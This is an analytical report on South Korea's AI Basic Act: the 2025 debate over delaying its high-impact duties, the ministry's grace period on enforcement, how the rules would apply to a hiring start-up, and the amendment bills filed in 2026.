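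On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the EU's high-risk rules by up to 16 months. This was the most relevant example for supporters of delay, because South Korea had partly copied the EU's rules, but it came too late for most of the debate. The proposed delay was also about half as long as the one in Hwang's bill. Deregulation in the United States had limits too, as the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

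The claim that regulation would leave South Korea behind is harder to test. At the February hearing, Science Minister Yoo Sang-im presented estimates from a March 2024 survey of how far each country trailed American AI technology: 0.9 years for China, 1.0 for Europe, 1.3 for South Korea and 1.5 for Japan. South Korea's gap existed before it had an AI law, so the Act cannot have caused it, and the figures can't show whether the new duties would widen it.

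Ahn Cheol-soo, the PPP member who filed one of the first AI bills in 2024, has made a version of this argument, but only after the Act took effect. In The Asia Business Daily's *Interview with Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party* (July 2026), he accepts that fundamental risks need regulation but wants the law to put more weight on promoting industry. He argues that South Korea, as a latecomer with less talent and capital, will struggle to compete if it applies the same strict rules as the leading countries. He proposes revising the Act at least once a year.

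## The case against delay, the compromise and what followed

The National Human Rights Commission, a state body whose opinions do not bind the Assembly, took up Hwang's three-year deferral on 1 September 2025. MLex's *South Korea rights commission supports regulatory provisions in AI law* (2025) reports that the Commission sent the Speaker a resolution asking for "careful consideration" of the bill. MLex attributes the bill to "ruling-party lawmakers". The ruling party in September was the Democratic Party, but the PPP was still in government when Hwang filed the bill in April, so a reader who missed the change of government could easily attribute the proposal to the PPP.

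### The arguments against delay

The Commission argued that the duties were necessary to keep AI transparent, safe and reliable from planning through development and operation. This argument counters the industry proposal to start the promotional provisions first and the regulatory ones two or three years later. Under that plan, companies would have spent those years designing subsidised products with no duty to manage their risks. The argument is strongest for Article 34, because a company can't easily add risk management and records to a finished system. It is weaker for the notice to users in Article 31, which a company can add at any time.

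Civic groups mostly attacked the claim that the rules were a heavy burden. They thought the Act was already too weak, and called the regulation in the November draft decree "virtually non-existent" (Lee, 2025, *S. Korea*). One of their examples was Hyundai Steel, which had put robotic patrol dogs into its Dangjin plant in August. Critics saw the robots as a way to monitor workers, but the ministry's rules generally left surveillance out of the high-impact class unless it directly endangered life or physical safety. Hospitals that use AI for diagnosis and banks that use it to assess loans had no duties either, because the ministry classed them as users.

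The Commission agreed with industry that the scope was unclear, but wanted clearer and stricter rules. In a further opinion on 21 December, it asked the ministry to specify the high-impact fields in the decree and to include at least the practices that other countries ban, such as emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. It also wanted the computing threshold for safety duties cut from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations, because no system in South Korea had reached the higher figure. More than a dozen civic groups and unions backed these points on 29 December in *The government must accept the National Human Rights Commission of Korea’s recommendations*, writing that the Act "must move beyond an industry-biased approach". The ministry could have clarified the rules without postponing them, but companies would still have needed some time to adapt, which the civic groups' statement doesn't address.

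Oh Byung-il, director of the Digital Justice Network, responded to the argument that other countries were loosening their rules by saying that the EU bans some uses of AI outright, while South Korea's Act "includes no prohibitions whatsoever". A week later, the European Commission proposed delaying the EU's high-risk rules. This weakened his reply only in part, because the proposal didn't remove the bans. South Korea's law would still have been the lighter one if both had taken effect on time.

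If, as the civic groups argued, the duties cover few systems and protect few people, starting them on time would achieve little, but delaying them would also relieve little burden. The groups wanted a stronger law, so for them a deferral would have been a step in the wrong direction.

### How the government arrived at a grace period

In July Bae, then the nominee for Science Minister, backed an amendment to suspend the fines, but by September the government had decided to delay them without amending the law. On 8 September the Science Ministry presented its draft decree to the president's AI strategy committee and confirmed that the duties would start in January 2026. Yoo (2025), in *South Korea rejects call for suspension of AI regulatory provisions*, reports that the government dismissed fears that the law would deter the domestic industry and offered a grace period for fines. It had not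 yet decided the length of that period. The ministry would respond to breaches during the grace period with corrective orders and guidance, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*.

The grace period on fines was closer to a deferral than it looked. In *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, Min (2025), a privacy lawyer, quotes ministry documents that describe the aim as an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium", and concludes that the Act has become largely symbolic. But a pause on fines alone is not identical to a moratorium, because the duties and the orders remain. Min also describes the grace period as lasting several years, which was premature, since the ministry later promised only "at least one year".

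The one-year minimum first appeared with the revised draft decree of 12 November. The grace period still covered only fines, and the Ministry of Science and ICT was collecting opinions on how it should work. The ministry also promised a support centre, expert advice, and money towards verification, certification and impact assessments.

Companies feared false accusations by competitors, so the draft decree also let the ministry decline to investigate complaints made for an improper purpose. The Human Rights Commission wanted this exception deleted, arguing that the Act gave the ministry no authority to create such exceptions by decree.

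On 24 December, two days after the comment period closed, the ministry again refused to suspend the duties and said it would keep the decree largely as drafted, according to *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025). The Commission therefore got little of what it had asked for three days earlier. The final decree kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and required records to be kept for five years, not the ten the Commission had wanted.

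Industry did better when, on 21 January 2026, the day before the Act took effect, the government confirmed a grace period of at least one year for investigations as well as fines (Yoo, 2026, *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*). According to Shin & Kim, the pause also covers corrective orders. The ministry will investigate only in very exceptional circumstances, such as loss of life or human rights violations that become serious social issues. The pause is much closer to the moratorium in the ministry's documents than the September plan was, although the duties remain law.

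The grace period is the ministry's enforcement policy, which the Assembly never voted on, so the ministry can extend it without a bill. It was still running in early December 2026 and cannot end before 22 January 2027. *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a July 2026 analysis for the Stimson Center, an American think tank, treated an extension as undecided and argued against one (Lee, 2026). Lee recommended phasing in enforcement and raising the maximum fine, which she considered too small to matter to most medium-sized and large companies.

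Her analysis also contains the best evidence for some kind of transition period. In a Startup Alliance survey of 101 South Korean AI start-ups in December 2025, 98% did not feel ready to comply. This is believable because the final rules had not yet been published. Whether a pause on enforcement was enough depends on what a start-up would have had to do to comply.

### A hiring start-up under each approach

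A start-up in Seoul might sell employers a program that screens job applications. The program scores applicants and rejects the weakest without a recruiter's involvement. It also uses a language model, well below the Article 32 threshold, to write a short assessment of each applicant. The program counts as high-impact AI under the ministry's guidelines because it is fully automated. Article 36 does not apply because the company has an office in South Korea.

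The table shows the start-up's position in 2026 under the Act as passed, under Hwang's deferral and under a grace period that covers only fines. The first column of results is based on normal enforcement, with no grace period.

| Duty | Act as passed | Articles 31 to 35 deferred for three years | Grace period for fines only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell employers that the program uses AI (31(1)) | Applies. Fine of up to 30 million won | No duty until January 2029 | Applies. No fine for now |
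| Mark the written assessments as AI output (31(2)) | Applies. Order, then a fine for disobeying it | No duty until January 2029 | Applies. Order, but no fine for now |
| Check whether the program is high-impact (33) | Applies. No separate sanction | No duty until January 2029 | Applies. No separate sanction |
| Manage risks, plan explanations, protect users, assign human oversight and keep records (34) | Applies. Order, then a fine for disobeying it | No duty until January 2029 | Applies. Order, but no fine for now |
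| Try to assess the effect on basic rights (35) | Applies as a duty to make an effort. No separate sanction | No duty until January 2029 | Applies as a duty to make an effort. No separate sanction |

Under the Act as passed, Article 34 creates most of the start-up's work. If the start-up is unsure whether the article applies, it can ask the ministry, which under the November draft has 30 days to answer and can extend that once by 30 days. A start-up that asked on the day the guidelines came out could have waited until late March for an answer, with the duties already in force.

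A deferral would have removed this work for three years. Other laws, such as the Personal Information Protection Act, would still have applied. Min expects meaningful oversight of AI to come from that law anyway.

A grace period for fines helps a conscientious start-up very little. The start-up still has to write the same plans and keep the same records from the first day, and it avoids only a fine that it would probably never have received. A company that does nothing during the period gains the most, though the ministry can fine it once the period ends if it still hasn't given the required notice.

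The ministry's policy for 2026 is more generous than the last column, because it normally holds back investigations and orders too. But a hiring company should be careful about relying on it. The ministry's own example of a harm to consider in an impact assessment is gender discrimination against job seekers. If the program unfairly rejected women and this caused a public outcry, the ministry might treat it as one of the exceptional cases it investigates during the grace period.

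A small change to the product would matter more than any of these policies. If a recruiter made the final decision, the guidelines would normally exclude the program from the high-impact class, and Articles 34 and 35 would no longer apply. The start-up would still have to carry out the check under Article 33 and meet the notice and labelling duties for its written assessments. This exclusion seems inconsistent with one of the ministry's November examples for impact assessments, in which recruitment staff use a system for reference.

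The rejected applicants gain no direct rights under any of these approaches, because the employer counts as a user. In an interview by 김성이 (2026), *‘영향받는 자’의 권리*, Chang Yeo-kyung, executive director of the Institute for Digital Rights, says the Act's biggest problem is its exemption for companies and hospitals that use AI. She wants the law to give "affected persons" rights, including a right to an explanation, and starting the Act on time did not provide them.

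### The amendment of December 2025

The Assembly passed the first amendment to the Act on 30 December 2025. The amendment left "contentious regulatory and penalty frameworks unchanged", according to *South Korea AI Basic Act amendment approved* (Yoo, 2025). The Korea Legislation Research Institute's contents list for the amended Act still includes Articles 31 to 36, 40 and 43.

The changes were about government support and organisation. Those that needed no further rules, such as the reorganisation of the president's AI committee and support for specialists, took effect on 22 January 2026 with the rest of the Act. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) describes the measures scheduled for 21 July, once the ministry had added the details to the decree:

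- public bodies must give AI products and services priority consideration when they buy
- the state and local governments may help people pay for AI services
- ministries can use a public venture fund to support AI start-ups
- universities and companies can set up AI research institutes with the ministry's permission
- policymakers must let groups that have difficulty using AI take part in making policy

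The draft decree counted job seekers among these disadvantaged groups, along with farmers, fishers and employees of small firms outside the capital region. A job seeker could therefore get help paying for an AI service.

Neither Yoo nor Shin & Kim breaks the vote down by party, so it is unclear how PPP members voted. Their votes would be weak evidence of their views on delay, because members could support the subsidies and research institutes whether they wanted the duties postponed or started on time.

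Companies still cited the criteria for high-impact AI as a problem when the remaining provisions took effect in July 2026, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026). Industry had made the same complaint at the February 2025 hearing, and half a year of guidance without fines had not resolved it.

### PPP members' bills in 2026

Three PPP members each proposed a bill to amend the Act in 2026. As reported, none of the bills would postpone the Act's duties or fines. Choi Eun-seok, a member for Daegu, announced the first on 3 February. It would require the government's AI master plan to include measures for job losses and changes in employment, such as retraining and help for workers who have to change jobs, but would add no duties for companies. According to Asia Business Daily's *Choi Eunseok*, Choi pointed to the Hyundai Motor union's opposition to the humanoid robot Atlas.

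Ahn Cheol-soo's bill of 26 July would divide the labelling duty between developers and the businesses that build services on their models. Developers would add machine-readable marks to AI output, and service businesses would add marks that people can recognise (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). This division would help reduce the confusion caused by the Act's single category of operator. It also fits the plans of the president's AI council, which Park reports has called for amendments to correct how the Act assigns responsibility.

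Whether Ahn's bill lightens the rules depends on the company. Developers would no longer be unsure whether they also need a visible label. But the current decree lets service businesses use a machine-readable watermark for ordinary output, so requiring a visible one would be stricter unless the bill keeps that exception. This makes the bill hard to call deregulation, even though Ahn argued that same month for a law with more weight on promotion. A Democratic bill of 8 July, proposed by Kim Woo-young and 16 colleagues, would more clearly relax the rules. It would drop the labelling duty where AI only helps with simple editing, such as correcting colours or generating a background.

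Kim Sung-won's bill, which he and nine others filed on 3 August, would add regulation. It would let the state designate and manage AI models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety, and set up a system for responding to AI-related cyber threats. Its stated reason is that powerful new models have made such threats real, while the Act has only general rules on high-impact AI. In 2024 Kim had sponsored the most permissive of the PPP's AI bills, built around "allow first, regulate later". The two bills are compatible if he wants light rules for ordinary products and state control of a few dangerous models, but the new bill would give the government a power that it lacks under the current Act.

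Members of other parties also mostly proposed adding duties that summer. Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party wanted operators to set limits in advance on what AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) may do. Jeon Jong-deok of the small Progressive Party wanted to class AI that assigns work or manages staff as high-impact. In all, members filed nine amendments to the Act between 22 June and 3 August, and none of the eight that 안 describes proposes a delay.

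On 7 August, seven of the nine bills were before the Science and ICT Committee and two were still open for public comment, probably including Kim Sung-won's, which was then four days old. There is no sign that any of the three PPP bills has passed. Newspim's *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과* (2026) reported in October that another amendment had passed, but the article's summary of it covers only data, including a duty to supply AI training data from government projects to a public platform called AI Hub.

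The bills may become part of a larger revision. On 6 November 2026 the president's AI strategy committee decided that the government should amend the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, according to *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026). But the committee wants separate legislation for defence and security, which the Act does not cover. Kim Sung-won's proposal could fall under either approach, since it deals with both national security and public safety.
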